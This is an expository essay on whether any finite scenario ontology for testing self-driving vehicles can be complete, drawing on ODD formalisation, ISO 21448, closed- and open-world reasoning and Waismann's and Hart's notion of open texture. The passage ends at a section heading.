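# The open-world problem: can any finite scenario ontology be complete?

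## Scenario ontologies and four meanings of completeness

Road driving alone cannot supply enough evidence that a self-driving vehicle is safe, because serious crashes are rare per kilometre. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) points out that the usual calculation of how far to drive gives infeasible distances at higher levels of automation. Engineers therefore also construct traffic situations, mostly in simulation, from a list of things that can vary, such as the road layout, the weather and what other road users do. The open-world problem is an objection to this common way of testing self-driving vehicles and other machines that run on learned software: nobody can write a list that includes everything that matters. If the list has a gap, a vehicle can pass every test and still fail on the road for a reason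 that the tests could not have revealed.

Whether the objection succeeds depends on what "complete" means for such a list. The word has at least four meanings here, and distinguishing them requires some terms from scenario testing.

### Scenes, scenarios and ontologies

In *Defining and Substantiating the Terms Scene, Situation, and Scenario for Automated Driving*, Ulbrich, Menzel and colleagues define a scene as a snapshot of the stationary surroundings, everything that moves or could move, the state of each actor and observer, and the relations among them. A scenario is a sequence of scenes linked by actions and events, and a scenario with pass-fail criteria is a test case. For example, a car nearing a zebra crossing as a woman steps off the kerb is a scene. The sequence in which the car brakes, waits and drives on after she has crossed is a scenario. Adding the rule that the car must not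 touch her makes it a test case.

A scenario ontology is a finite, explicit vocabulary of object types, properties and relations from which testers build scenarios. A dimension is a property that the ontology allows to vary. *A Comprehensive Review on Ontologies for Scenario-based Testing* (Zipfl, Koch and Zöllner, 2023) lists the usual parts of an ontology: concepts such as "pedestrian" or "lane", relations between them, attributes with values, individual instances, and axioms that constrain how to interpret the rest. *Ontology based Scene Creation for the Development of Automated Vehicles* (Bagschik, Menzel and Maurer, 2017) arranges its ontology in five layers: the road, traffic infrastructure such as signs, temporary changes such as roadworks, stationary and moving objects, and the environment.

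Ontologies differ a good deal in what they include. Among those that Zipfl and colleagues review, one for labelling images has entries for pedestrians' clothes and for colours. Another omits weather because its makers wanted to test only the decision-making component. Neither choice is a mistake, but both required someone's judgment. De Gelder, Paardekooper and colleagues (2020) concede in a footnote to *Towards an Ontology for Scenario Definition for the Assessment of Automated Vehicles* that relevance is subjective and that the composer of a scenario typically judges it. Their own framework lists size, weight, colour and radar cross section as possible properties of a physical object, and ends the list with "etc."

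Testers also work at different levels of detail, and Menzel and colleagues proposed three in *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles* (2018). A functional scenario describes a situation in words, such as a vehicle turning right while a bicycle crosses the street. A logical scenario gives each dimension a range, and a concrete scenario gives each a single value. In the example in *SceML* (2021), the logical version of the right turn has a lane 2.5 to 3.5 metres wide, a vehicle moving at 1.0 to 2.0 metres per second and a bicycle moving at 0.8 to 1.2. One concrete version has a 3.0-metre lane, with the vehicle moving at 1.3 metres per second and the bicycle at 1.0. Since the ranges are continuous, one logical scenario contains infinitely many concrete ones, so testers can run only a sample.

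### The operational design domain

No current automated vehicle works everywhere, so manufacturers state where each one is supposed to work. Shakeri (2024), in *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*, starts from the operational domain, meaning the attributes of the physical surroundings in which vehicles move (terrain, infrastructure, environmental phenomena and traffic). The operational design domain (ODD) is the subset of the operational domain in which engineers designed a particular system to operate safely. If the attributes have the value sets D₁, D₂, …, Dₙ, the operational domain is the set of all their combinations, D₁ × D₂ × … × Dₙ, and an ODD specification is a finite set of statements that selects a subset of these combinations. Shakeri's example has three statements: motorways only, no pedestrians, and at most 60 km/h.

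A statement of this sort restricts only the attribute it mentions. Shakeri notes that some standards might include asphalt type because it affects handling, while others leave it out as too detailed. A manufacturer who follows the shorter list has formally declared the vehicle fit for every type of asphalt. An ODD can therefore narrow the conditions a vehicle must handle, but only for attributes that someone thought of.

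### A shuttle that passes every test

Suppose a company runs a small driverless shuttle on a university campus. A neural network controls the braking using camera images. The testers vary three dimensions: the shuttle's speed (5 to 25 km/h), its distance from a pedestrian who steps into the road (15 to 40 metres), and the road's friction coefficient (from 0.3, very slippery, to 0.9, dry asphalt).

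They look for trouble by falsification. A proof of safety would have to cover every input, whereas falsification, as *D4+* (2025) explains, needs only one input for which the safety property fails. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) separates this task from two others, finding the most likely failure and estimating how probable failure is. To run the search, the testers choose a function that turns negative when the property fails, and an optimisation algorithm then tries to push it as low as it will go. For the shuttle the obvious choice is the gap that remains between bumper and pedestrian:

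m(v, d, μ) = d − vt − v²/(2μg)

Here v is the speed, d the initial distance, μ the friction coefficient, g the acceleration due to gravity (9.81 m/s²) and t the delay before the brakes take effect, say half a second. The shuttle travels vt during the delay and v²/(2μg) while braking. In a real campaign the gap would come from simulation, because the testers also want to know how quickly the network reacts, but the formula shows that the algorithm will move towards high speed, short distance and low friction. The worst case in the three ranges is 25 km/h, 15 metres and a friction coefficient of 0.3, which still leaves a gap of about 3.3 metres, so the testers report that they found no failure.

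Every simulated pedestrian wore dark blue, which was the pedestrian model's default, and clothing colour was never a dimension. If the network does not recognise people in yellow, the brakes never come on for a pedestrian in a yellow coat, and the delay t is no longer half a second. The algorithm cannot reach that case, even with a million more runs, because it can change only v, d and μ, and more runs would just sample those three ranges more finely.

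A search can also miss failures inside its own ranges. *Clustering-based Criticality Analysis for Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) cites work in which a regular grid over the parameter ranges missed scenarios more critical than the ones it contained. More runs or a better algorithm can fix that kind of miss, but not one like the coat, which lies outside the ranges.

The coat example has a real counterpart. Phil Koopman's *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* reports that his team found that an early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing. Its training had apparently included neither rain nor construction zones, where people wear yellow. The report is a footnote that gives no failure rate and doesn't name the system, so it shows that such a gap can occur but gives little evidence of how often. Koopman's conference slides (2026) class people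 dressed in yellow as a novel attribute of a common object, and an elephant on a city street as a novel object. A team trying to think of gaps will probably come up with the elephant, but the coat is easier to overlook because "pedestrian" is already on the list.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which rates cars in the United States, has measured a closely related problem. Its standard pedestrian test uses dummies dressed in black shirts and blue trousers, and the Honda CR-V earned an "advanced" rating in the night-time version. *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) describes a study in which the institute changed the dummy's clothing. It drove three 2023 models at 25 mph towards an adult dummy under three levels of road lighting. The CR-V hit the dummy in 84% of runs and the Mazda CX-5 in 88%, and neither slowed at all when the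 dummy wore reflective strips on its limbs. The Subaru Forester avoided a collision in all but one run.

Clothing does not explain all of this. On an unlit road with low beams, the CR-V did not slow for a dummy in black either. Under the brightest lighting, it slowed by 39% for black clothes and 62% for white ones, but did not slow for a reflective jacket. On the unlit road, the CX-5 slowed more for the jacket than for black clothes (53% against 30%), but under the brightest lighting it slowed less for the jacket (62% against 84%). A tester who had added clothing to the list but tried it at only one light level would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the other. IIHS does not know why the strips caused two of the three systems to fail.

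### Known and unknown scenarios

Nothing in the shuttle is broken, which puts its failure within the scope of ISO 21448, the standard that ISO published as *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022). It concerns hazards that arise although no component has malfunctioned, because the specification or the system's performance falls short of what the situation demands. Patel, Jung and Khatun (2025), in *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality*, set out the four areas into which the standard sorts scenarios:

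| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1 | Area 2 |
| Unknown | Area 4 | Area 3 |

The aim is to reduce the risk in Areas 2 and 3. An Area 3 scenario moves to Area 2 when somebody discovers it, and to Area 1 once engineers have dealt with it. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) describes a way to automate the discovery. Software generates layouts for a simulator, and a layout counts as a discovered Area 3 scenario if the navigation software breaches a safety boundary in it.

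The pedestrian in the yellow coat belongs in Area 3 (unknown and hazardous), but the testers' records would put her in Area 1 (known and not hazardous). Her entry has the same speed (15 km/h), distance (20 metres) and friction (0.8) as the entry for a pedestrian in blue for whom the shuttle stopped. Sorting scenarios into the four areas requires a vocabulary for telling them apart. A scenario can therefore be unknown because nobody has tried its combination of listed values, or because the list cannot express the difference that matters. Automated generation helps with untried combinations, but it cannot produce a layout that its file format cannot encode.

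ISO's 2021 draft of the standard defines an "insufficiency of specification" as a specification, possibly incomplete, that leads to hazardous behaviour under some triggering condition. A note adds that the insufficiency may be unknown at a given time. One of the draft's examples is a system that cannot handle uncommon road signs.

### Four senses of completeness

O(s) is the description of a real situation s in a given ontology, meaning the situation's value on every dimension. A list could be complete in any of the following senses.

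*Descriptive completeness* means that the ontology can express every difference between two real situations, so O(s) and O(s′) differ whenever s and s′ differ at all. The shuttle's list does not meet this standard, and adding colour would not be enough, because coats also differ in fabric, cut and how wet they are. Ulbrich and colleagues hold that the representation of a scene can be all-encompassing only in a simulated world. They are referring to what an observer can perceive, but a similar point holds for vocabularies. A simulator contains only what its programmers put there, so the vocabulary they used describes it fully. The shuttle's testers worked in a world where clothing never varied, which may be why nobody noticed the gap. Descriptive completeness is unattainable for real roads, and it is more than any safety test needs.

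*Exhaustive classification* means that every real situation falls into some class, however coarse. The shuttle's ontology can meet this standard. Every encounter with a pedestrian has some speed, distance and friction, and the testers can add a catch-all class for whatever lies outside the ranges. Every situation on the campus then belongs to a class, because it either fits one of the other classes or goes into the catch-all. This guarantee is purely logical, so it gives no information about braking. The woman in yellow shares a class with people in blue, and the failure occurs within that class.

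*Relevance completeness* means that the ontology represents every factor that can change whether the system behaves safely. If O(s) = O(s′), then (chance aside) the system behaves safely in both situations or in neither. This is the sense of completeness that makes the open-world problem serious, and the shuttle's list lacks it. One pair of situations with different outcomes is enough to refute it, such as a yellow coat and a blue coat at the same speed, distance and friction. A thousand pairs with matching outcomes would not prove it, because some further factor might still matter. The definition mentions the system as well as the world because relevance depends on both, as the IIHS runs show. Three cars met the same dummy in the same outfits, and the clothing made a large difference to the Honda and the Mazda but hardly any to the Subaru. Studying traffic alone will therefore not settle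 which dimensions are relevant, since retraining the network might change the answer.

*Completeness up to residual risk* means that the expected harm from everything left out is below a stated limit. If one pedestrian in fifty on the campus wears yellow and the network misses half of them, the shuttle fails to brake in one encounter out of a hundred. If the company tolerates one such failure in a million encounters, this rate is ten thousand times too high. At a depot where everybody wears grey overalls and a yellow coat turns up once in ten million encounters, the same network would cause one such failure in twenty million encounters, which is within the limit. The list is complete in this sense only if the total expected harm from all its omissions, including those that nobody has named, is also below the limit.

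To see which sense implies which, give every dimension its full range of values, so that the only question is which dimensions are on the list. Exhaustive classification then comes free. Even a list with no dimensions has it, with the single class "something happens", and so it cannot imply any of the others. The remaining senses form a chain:

descriptive completeness ⇒ relevance completeness ⇒ completeness up to residual risk

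A descriptively complete ontology can express every difference, including those that bear on safety, so it is also relevance complete. If the factors an ontology leaves out never change whether the system behaves safely, they add no harm, so a relevance-complete ontology also meets any limit on the risk from omitted factors. Neither converse holds. A list without shoelace colour is not descriptively complete, but it can be relevance complete, provided the network never reacts to shoelaces. The depot example shows how a list can meet a risk limit while lacking a relevant factor.

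Showing that no list describes the world in full, or that every situation falls into some class, therefore does not settle whether testing works. The debate should be about relevance and residual risk.

### Completeness and coverage

Test reports usually contain a different quantity, coverage, which is the measurable share of an already defined scenario space that the data or tests reach. Betschinske and colleagues quote ISO 21448 as requiring "sufficient coverage of the relevant scenario space". Whether a set of tests meets that requirement depends heavily on what counts as relevant. If the shuttle's scenario space consists of its three ranges, each divided into ten intervals, it has 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 cells, and at least one test in each cell gives 100% coverage of that space.

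Adding clothing colour, with ten values, expands the space to 10,000 cells. The old tests all put the pedestrian in dark blue, so they occupy only 1,000 of those cells, and coverage drops to 10% although neither the shuttle nor the tests have changed. Another ten-value dimension that the old tests also held fixed would reduce coverage to 1%. Coverage is the fraction of the ontology's cells that have been tested, so a score of 100% on three dimensions does not rule out a missing fourth, or a missing fortieth. A longer list of dimensions lowers the score, which gives a team whose managers judge it by coverage a reason to keep the list short.

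The literature does not always distinguish completeness from coverage. De Gelder and colleagues separate the completeness of a set of scenario categories from the completeness of the scenarios within each category, but the latter is closer to coverage. Bagschik and colleagues warn that catalogues written by experts cannot guarantee completeness "in terms of identifying all possible combinations", and they propose generating scenes from an ontology by computer. A computer will pair every listed road with every listed weather condition far more reliably than a panel of experts would, but it can put a pedestrian in a yellow coat only if somebody has already entered coats and colours in the ontology. Studies that argue for a complete catalogue raise the same question of whether their evidence shows that the tests cover the whole list or that the list contains everything it should.

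## The open-world assumption and what it implies for a list of dimensions

Engineers usually pair an ontology with a reasoner, a program that derives conclusions from the ontology's statements. If they use the reasoner to check whether the list of dimensions is complete, the result depends on a convention about what to conclude when the ontology neither proves nor disproves a statement.

### Two conventions about silence

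*On Closed World Data Bases* (Reiter, 1977) describes two ways to interpret a missing database entry. Under the closed-world assumption, a statement that can't be proved from the database counts as false. If no entry shows that Air Canada flight 103 connects Vancouver with Toulouse, then it doesn't. Under the open-world assumption, the missing entry leaves the question undecided. Reiter gives an example with four teachers, a, b, c and d. The database lists a and b as teaching student B and has no such entry for c or d. A closed-world query for the teachers who do not teach B returns c and d. An open-world query returns nobody, because the database contains no statement that c or d does not teach B.

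The closed-world convention saves a lot of writing, since negative facts usually far outnumber positive ones, but Reiter points out that it "presumes total knowledge about the domain". He thought most applications justified this. An airline can meet the requirement because it decides which flights exist and its staff enter them in the database, whereas no one keeps a complete list of what pedestrians wear.

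The Web Ontology Language (OWL) follows the open-world assumption. Westhofen, Neurohr and colleagues (2022) used it to write their Automotive Urban Traffic Ontology (A.U.T.O.), and they give an example of the benefit in *Using Ontologies for the Formalization and Recognition of Criticality for Automated Driving*. If a perception system misses a person in a carnival costume, the reasoner has no record of anyone in the scene, but it will not conclude that the scene is empty. This is the safer default. Anyone writing an ODD specification faces a similar choice, because a condition they don't list can count as permitted or as forbidden.

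### What can be unknown

Westhofen and colleagues also call urban traffic "open" in a different sense, meaning that new classes, properties and behaviours can appear in it without notice. The open-world assumption is narrower, since it governs only what a reasoner may conclude from its axioms. How much the assumption helps depends on what the testers don't know.

| What is unknown | Example on the shuttle's campus | What would close the gap in logic |
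|---|---|---|
| A fact about a known object | Whether the road user by the library is a pedestrian | The closed-world assumption, or in some cases a covering axiom |
| An object | A second pedestrian behind a parked van | Domain closure |
| A predicate (a property, class or relation) | The colour of anybody's coat | Neither of these |

Domain closure is the assumption that the listed individuals are the only ones there are. If their names are c₁ to cₙ, it reads:

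∀x (x = c₁ ∨ x = c₂ ∨ … ∨ x = cₙ)

*Towards a Logical Reconstruction of Database Theory* (Reiter, 1981) states the domain-closure assumption, that the only individuals are the listed ones, separately from the closed-world assumption. The distinction matters because a team can know everything about the people on its list and still overlook a person behind a van. Similarly, a covering axiom states that every member of a class belongs to at least one of the listed subclasses.

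### A covering axiom meets a delivery robot

Suppose an ontology contains two axioms, that every pedestrian is a road user and that every vehicle is a road user. A sensor then reports an object r that is a road user and is not a vehicle. Most people would conclude that r is a pedestrian, but this does not follow. Imagine a world whose only object is a road user of some other kind. Both axioms hold there, and so does the sensor's report, so no valid proof can show that r is a pedestrian. To get that conclusion, somebody has to add a covering axiom:

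RoadUser ⊑ Pedestrian ⊔ Vehicle

The symbol ⊑ means "is included in" and ⊔ means "or". Now r must be a pedestrian or a vehicle, and it is not a vehicle, so it is a pedestrian.

The closed-world assumption can't replace the covering axiom, and here it gives the opposite answer. Without the axiom, nothing proves that r is a pedestrian, so a closed-world reasoner concludes that it is not one. Combining the two can produce a contradiction. If the sensor reports only that r is a road user, the reasoner can prove neither "r is a pedestrian" nor "r is a vehicle". The closed-world assumption then makes both false, but the covering axiom requires at least one to be true. Reiter found that either/or statements can cause this inconsistency. He also proved that a consistent database stays consistent under the closed-world assumption if each of its clauses has at most one positive part.

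Now let r be a delivery robot, a knee-high box on six wheels that is using the zebra crossing. The ontology reserves "vehicle" for things that carry people, so the sensor correctly reports that r is not a vehicle, and the reasoner concludes that r is a pedestrian. The inference is valid, but the covering axiom has been false since the first robot arrived on campus. Every other axiom about pedestrians now applies to r too. If one of them states that pedestrians are human, and the sensor reports that r is not, the reasoner will find a contradiction. The engineers can then add a class for robots.

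Strictly speaking, "delivery robot" was a missing predicate too. But a missing class is easier to notice than a missing property, because an object that fits no listed class can contradict a covering axiom. The woman in the yellow coat is correctly listed as a pedestrian, so she causes no contradiction.

A.U.T.O. contains both closed and open definitions. Westhofen and colleagues define a vulnerable road user as a bicyclist or a pedestrian, and a pedestrian as a human who is not driving a vehicle. A guide dog therefore cannot be a vulnerable road user, as long as the ontology also states that no dog is a human. They also list kindergartens, schools and retirement homes as buildings that attract unpredictable road users, but mark the list "not exhaustive", so a hospital could still qualify. OWL permits both kinds of definition, and whoever writes the ontology has to choose between them for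 each term.

### Why these axioms cannot reach a missing dimension

Domain closure and covering axioms both use the ontology's existing vocabulary. No axiom in the shuttle ontology mentions colour, so if all the axioms are true in a situation, they remain true when the colour of every coat in it is changed. The axioms are compatible with every arrangement of colours, and no reasoner can derive from them whether colour matters. The same is true of any other property the ontology has no word for, however thoroughly the testers have closed off the objects and facts it can express.

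The open-world assumption doesn't help with this either. In the carnival example, the ontology had a concept for traffic participants, so the reasoner could leave open whether one was present. The shuttle's ontology has no statement about colour, so its reasoner has nothing to leave open about the colour of a coat.

The testers could come closer by adding a term for the outcome of an encounter and an axiom that any two encounters with the same speed, distance and friction have the same outcome. Chance aside, this axiom expresses relevance completeness within the ontology. If the shuttle stopped for a pedestrian in a dark blue coat but not for one in a yellow coat at the same three values, the records would contradict the axiom. The reasoner would detect the contradiction but could not identify the coat as the cause. So a finite ontology can contain the claim that its list is complete, and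 experience can refute that claim. But the coat cannot produce the contradiction as long as every simulated pedestrian wears dark blue.

### The argument from a missing baseline

Cui, Dicheva and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Scenario-based Testing for Automated Driving Systems*, connect the open-world assumption directly with completeness. Under that assumption, they write, nobody can claim that an ontology is complete, or even that it covers enough, without a baseline ontology to compare it with. They give the argument in a single sentence. Spelled out, it seems to need four premises:

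1. An ontology is complete only if it lacks nothing that it should contain.
2. Under the open-world assumption, an element's absence from the ontology does not show that the element doesn't exist or doesn't matter.
3. The only other way to show that nothing is missing is to compare the ontology with a baseline that lists everything it should contain.
4. Nobody has such a baseline for driving scenarios.

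It follows that nobody is in a position to claim that a scenario ontology is complete.

The claim that there is no baseline fits what practitioners report. In interviews for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of testing at several companies, participants found it unclear when coverage is sufficient and reported no established method for deciding. *From Research to Practice* (2026), a review of research that practitioners helped assess, looked for work on the completeness of testing for end-to-end driving systems. It included one study, whose approach does not ensure absolute completeness.

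Cui and colleagues used ISO 34504, a 2024 standard on categorising test scenarios, as a stand-in baseline. They extracted 495 concepts from it with ChatGPT, had two people check the result, and measured how close in meaning these were to the concepts in three ontologies. A.U.T.O. had 10 matching concepts, the industry's OpenXOntology had 51, and their own had 39. The highest figure is only about a tenth of 495. These counts are hard to interpret because a match required a similarity score above 0.85, and a different threshold would have changed all three. A low count might also reflect different naming rather than missing content.

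Even a perfect score would not have shown that the ontology was complete. If the standard omits clothing, an ontology could match all 495 concepts and omit it too. Comparison with a baseline measures agreement with the people who wrote it, and someone would still have to show that their list was complete.

The weakest premise is that only a baseline could show that a list is complete. Database researchers work under the open-world assumption and still make claims about completeness. *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases* (2023) surveys their methods, which include formal assertions that some part of a database is complete, assertions about how many items of a kind exist, and statistical estimates of how much is missing. If the university has a record that the campus has four car parks, and the database contains four, its list of car parks is complete. Checking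 this requires a reliable count but no second list. But nobody has such a count for the properties that can affect a neural network.

How a system is built can also be evidence that a dimension is irrelevant. A shuttle with no microphone cannot react to a pedestrian's humming, so the testers may leave humming out without consulting any baseline. But such arguments rule out only one dimension at a time, and someone has to think of each one first. Statistical estimates are a more serious alternative because they might put an upper bound on the total harm from omissions that nobody has named.

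Cui and colleagues are right that inspecting an ontology cannot show it to be complete. They also make the stronger claim that, without a baseline, nobody can say even that an ontology covers enough. That claim needs an argument that statistical evidence can't show sufficient coverage either, and the open-world assumption doesn't provide one.

### Whether a rule of inference can settle the matter

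Suppose the testers list speed, distance and friction as the properties that affect the shuttle's braking. A visitor then introduces the term "coat colour" and asks whether it belongs on the list. An open-world reasoner returns "unknown" and a closed-world reasoner returns "no", but the network misses people in yellow in both cases.

The open-world and closed-world assumptions each determine what follows from a set of statements. Finding out whether those statements are true of the campus requires observation or experiment. OWL is therefore not the reason the list is incomplete, and moving the ontology to a closed-world database would not fix it. The open-world problem would remain even if every scenario ontology used the closed-world assumption. It would probably be harder to notice, because the reasoner would return "false" for anything it could not derive.

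The same limit applies when a reasoner checks whether a list of scenario classes is complete. Westhofen and colleagues designed A.U.T.O. partly to check whether every scenario falls into at least one of a given set of classes, and they give the example of right turns and left turns. A reasoner can confirm that this division is complete if the axioms imply that every scenario is one or the other, but a car driving straight on would show that those axioms are false. The check can find cases that the ontology allows but the classes omit, though not cases that the axioms wrongly exclude.

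### Why Gödel's theorems do not apply

A missing dimension is a gap in an ontology's language, which is a different kind of incompleteness from the one in Gödel's incompleteness theorems. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* explains that, by the first theorem, any consistent formal system with enough arithmetic has statements *in its own language* that it can neither prove nor disprove.

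A system can have either defect without the other. Tarski showed that the elementary theory of the real numbers, with addition and multiplication, is complete and that an algorithm can decide every statement in it. In this theory we can prove that the shuttle's gap, d − vt − v²/(2μg), stays above zero throughout the three test ranges, but the proof does not make the pedestrian in yellow any safer.

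### Adding "everything else"

A quick reply to all of this is to add a catch-all class. Kaplan and Garrick (1981) did this in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* to defend the Reactor Safety Study, a 1975 analysis of accident risks at American nuclear power plants. Critics had objected that the real list of accident scenarios is infinite and any analysis is finite, so no amount of care could make the results trustworthy. Kaplan and Garrick accepted the point but denied that it counted against building reactors, since an analysis of any alternative would have the same limitation.

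Kaplan and Garrick treat risk as a set of triplets, each consisting of a scenario, its probability and the damage it would do. To the N scenarios that the analysts have thought of, they add scenario N + 1, "other", which by definition contains all the rest and so makes the set "logically complete". They admit that this looks like a logical trick but call it "a little bit more than a trick", because it replaces a vague worry with the definite question of what probability the extra category should have. They propose to estimate that probability from the evidence that no such scenario has occurred so far.

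A catch-all class is reasonable in a risk estimate, because an analyst who has to enter a number for "other" cannot treat it as zero without saying so. It is of little use for testing, though, because a simulator needs values for the road, the weather and everyone present, and "everything else" supplies none. If a tester writes a scenario with an elephant in it, that scenario is added to the list, and the catch-all class still contains everything unlisted. The class also needs a figure for damage, which is hard to estimate for accidents that nobody has imagined.

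The yellow coat raises a further difficulty because its wearer falls into the same ordinary class as people in blue, not the catch-all class. Kaplan and Garrick recognise that their scenarios are really categories. "Pipe break", for instance, covers breaks of many kinds and sizes, and they expect each to cause slightly different damage. But for the shuttle, a difference within one category determines whether it stops normally or collides.

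This also weakens the evidence they want to use. They reason that if an "other" scenario had ever happened, somebody would have added it to the list. That is true for an elephant. But after a collision with a woman in a yellow coat, the investigators might well record a pedestrian at 20 metres on dry asphalt, find that the class already existed, and attribute the failure to chance, leaving the count for "other" at zero.

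The testers could instead add a catch-all *dimension*, "any other factor that affects safety", with the values present and absent. That would distinguish the yellow coat from the blue one and make the list relevance complete by definition. But nobody could set its value in a simulator, or determine it for a real encounter before seeing whether the shuttle stopped.

A catch-all class is more useful on the road than in the test plan. Engineers can program a vehicle to slow down for anything it detects but cannot classify. If the software had no covering axiom forcing the delivery robot into a familiar class, this rule would protect the robot, but not a pedestrian whom the network does not detect.

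## Open texture: why a listed category can still meet unforeseen cases

The ontology in the delivery-robot example reserved "vehicle" for things that carry people, but everyday English has no such rule. The robot has wheels and carries goods, as a van does, but it is knee-high, has no driver and uses the zebra crossing. Until such robots appeared, nobody had a reason to decide whether "vehicle" included them. So even when a category is on the list and everybody knows how to use it, an object may turn up that it neither clearly includes nor clearly excludes.

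The Vienna Circle philosopher Friedrich Waismann introduced the term "open texture" for this feature of words in *Verifiability* (1945, reprinted 1968). He was arguing against a crude form of verificationism, the view that a statement is meaningful only if observation could conclusively verify it.

### The cat and the gold

Waismann's first example is the statement "There is a cat next door" (quoted in Shapiro and Roberts, 2019, *Open Texture and Analyticity*). Someone goes next door, sees the cat, strokes it and hears it purr. Then the animal grows to a gigantic size, or comes back to life after dying. Looking harder won't settle whether it is a cat with extraordinary properties or a new species, because the observer can already see what the animal does. The question arises because people learned to use "cat" among animals that don't grow gigantic or come back to life.

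Waismann argues that even the definition of gold, which can draw on the characteristic lines in its spectrum, could meet an unforeseen case. He imagines a substance that looks like gold and passes every chemical test for it, but emits a new sort of radiation. To the objection that such things do not happen, he answers, "Quite so; but they might happen". People define gold only well enough to tell it from other metals, because they need no more than that. They could add a clause about radiation, but it would not cover other unforeseen cases.

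Ogleznev (2022), in *Friedrich Waismann's Open Texture Argument and Definability of Empirical Concepts*, explains the reasoning behind the examples in two steps. First, we cannot verify a statement conclusively because we cannot define its terms completely. Second, we cannot define them completely because no description of a real thing is ever complete. In Waismann's words, "Every description stretches, as it were, into a horizon of open possibilities". The second step rules out complete descriptions, which no list for real roads provides anyway. The first step matters more to testers because it means that a detail missing from the description can make it unclear what a category already on the list covers.

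Under Shapiro and Roberts's more exact definition, a predicate P has open texture if there could be an object *a* such that neither the established use of P nor the facts about *a* determine whether P applies to it. One possible object is enough, even one as improbable as a gigantic cat, so we cannot conclude from Waismann's argument alone that a test campaign leaves much risk.

### Vagueness, ambiguity and ignorance

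A word is vague if it has borderline cases in ordinary use. Waismann's examples are "heap" and "pink". When a student on the campus walks beside a bicycle, puts one foot on the pedal and pushes off, there is no exact moment when the pedestrian becomes a cyclist. The testers can fix this with a sharper rule, such as counting someone as a cyclist only when both feet are off the ground. Shapiro and Roberts do the same for "tall", with a cut-off at 1.835 metres. A sharper rule can't remove open texture, because nobody knows in advance what will raise the next doubt.

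Ambiguity also differs from open texture. "Crossing" can mean the painted stripes or the act of walking over them, but both meanings are established and context usually shows which one a speaker intends. An open-textured word may become ambiguous later. Shapiro and Roberts borrow the example of "mother" from Simon Blackburn's dictionary of philosophy. For a long time, speakers could assume that the woman who produced the egg also carried the child. Once technology separated these roles, the word's existing meaning did not settle which woman was the "real" mother, and people began to use terms such as "biological mother" and "gestational mother".

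People can be ignorant of an answer even when the terms involved have no open texture. Waismann's example is Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Mathematicians have exact definitions of all the terms, but nobody can check every even number one by one. On the campus, a figure behind a hedge may be a person or a statue. A better view would remove the uncertainty, which does not come from the meaning of "pedestrian".

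*Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture*, which traces the idea back to Wittgenstein, criticises Waismann for not properly distinguishing points about meaning from points about knowledge. He does mix the two in the cat passage, where he asks both whether the observer can be certain and what the observer should say. Shapiro and Roberts emphasise the second question, and testers should too, because better sensors can reduce ignorance but can't supply a missing decision about what a word covers.

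### Which words are affected

Waismann attributed open texture to most empirical concepts. Shapiro and Roberts find this intuitively right for artefacts such as cars, chairs and houses. The usual exceptions are natural kind terms, words that supposedly pick out a division in nature. On the view associated with Hilary Putnam and Saul Kripke, "gold" refers to whatever shares the underlying nature of the familiar samples, and science discovers what that nature is. Chemists now define gold by its atomic number, so Waismann's radiating metal is gold if and only if its atoms have 79 protons.

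Shapiro and Roberts take no side on the metaphysics, but point out that it is hard to say what makes a word a natural kind term. People also classify for different purposes. A cook groups tomatoes with lettuce, while a biologist groups them with oranges. Ogleznev goes further and treats open texture as part of the nature of an empirical concept, present whether or not the future brings surprises.

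Testers do not need to settle this dispute, because much of the vocabulary of a scenario ontology has open texture even if Putnam and Kripke are right about gold. "Ice" may well be a natural kind term, and perhaps "human" is too. But "lane", "vehicle" and "stop sign" name things that people made for a purpose, and "pedestrian" names a role that a human gives up by getting into a car.

### No vehicles in the park

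The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart applied the idea to law with the example of a rule that forbids vehicles in a public park. The rule plainly excludes cars. In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), Hart asks whether it also excludes bicycles, roller skates or an electric toy car. As Ogleznev notes, these cases are much less strange than Waismann's cat, since they involve known objects on the borderline of a word whose central meaning is clear. They are more useful here because people do take roller skates and toy cars onto roads.

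Hart gives two reasons why nobody could write a rule that settles every case beforehand. Lawmakers do not know all the combinations of circumstances that will arise, and so they have not decided what they want in the ones they failed to foresee. Those who wrote the park rule preferred quiet to cars, but they never weighed quiet against a child's pleasure in a toy car. Nobody can find that decision in a dictionary, because it was never made, so somebody has to make it when a child brings a toy car to the park.

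Hart writes that the difficulty would disappear in a world with only "a finite number of features" if we knew them all and every way they could combine. He adds that our world is plainly not like this. But a driving simulator comes close, because programmers chose a label for every object in it. Testers will therefore not encounter an open-textured case by accident in simulation, no matter how many tests they run.

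Hart first used the park rule in a 1958 exchange with Lon Fuller. Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, explains that Fuller offered a counterexample to show that a rule's wording could never determine a legal outcome by itself. In *Positivism and Fidelity to Law* (1958), Fuller asks about a working military truck that local people want to mount on a pedestal as a war memorial. The truck is certainly a vehicle, but it is doubtful whether the rule should keep it out. Similarly, a stop sign lying face up in the back of a parked lorry is certainly a stop sign, but drivers should not stop for it.

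These two kinds of gap affect relevance completeness, because its definition requires O(s), the description of a situation, to have a value. If one dimension is "type of road user", an object like the robot can leave that value undetermined. The definition also requires "behaves safely" to have a settled meaning. Suppose the shuttle can avoid hitting the robot only by braking so hard that a standing passenger falls over. If the company has never decided which outcome it prefers, there may be no fact about whether the shuttle passed the test.

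An unforeseen case is easy to handle once it has appeared. Shapiro and Roberts observe that speakers can decide whether the word applies, let it take on a second sense, or coin a new term. The testers could also try to settle every case in advance by defining a vehicle as anything with wheels and a motor. Hart warns that such a definition settles future cases "in the dark". The testers' definition would make an electric wheelchair a vehicle, and software that predicts that vehicles will keep to their lane would then predict the same of the wheelchair.

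### Two people holding a stop sign

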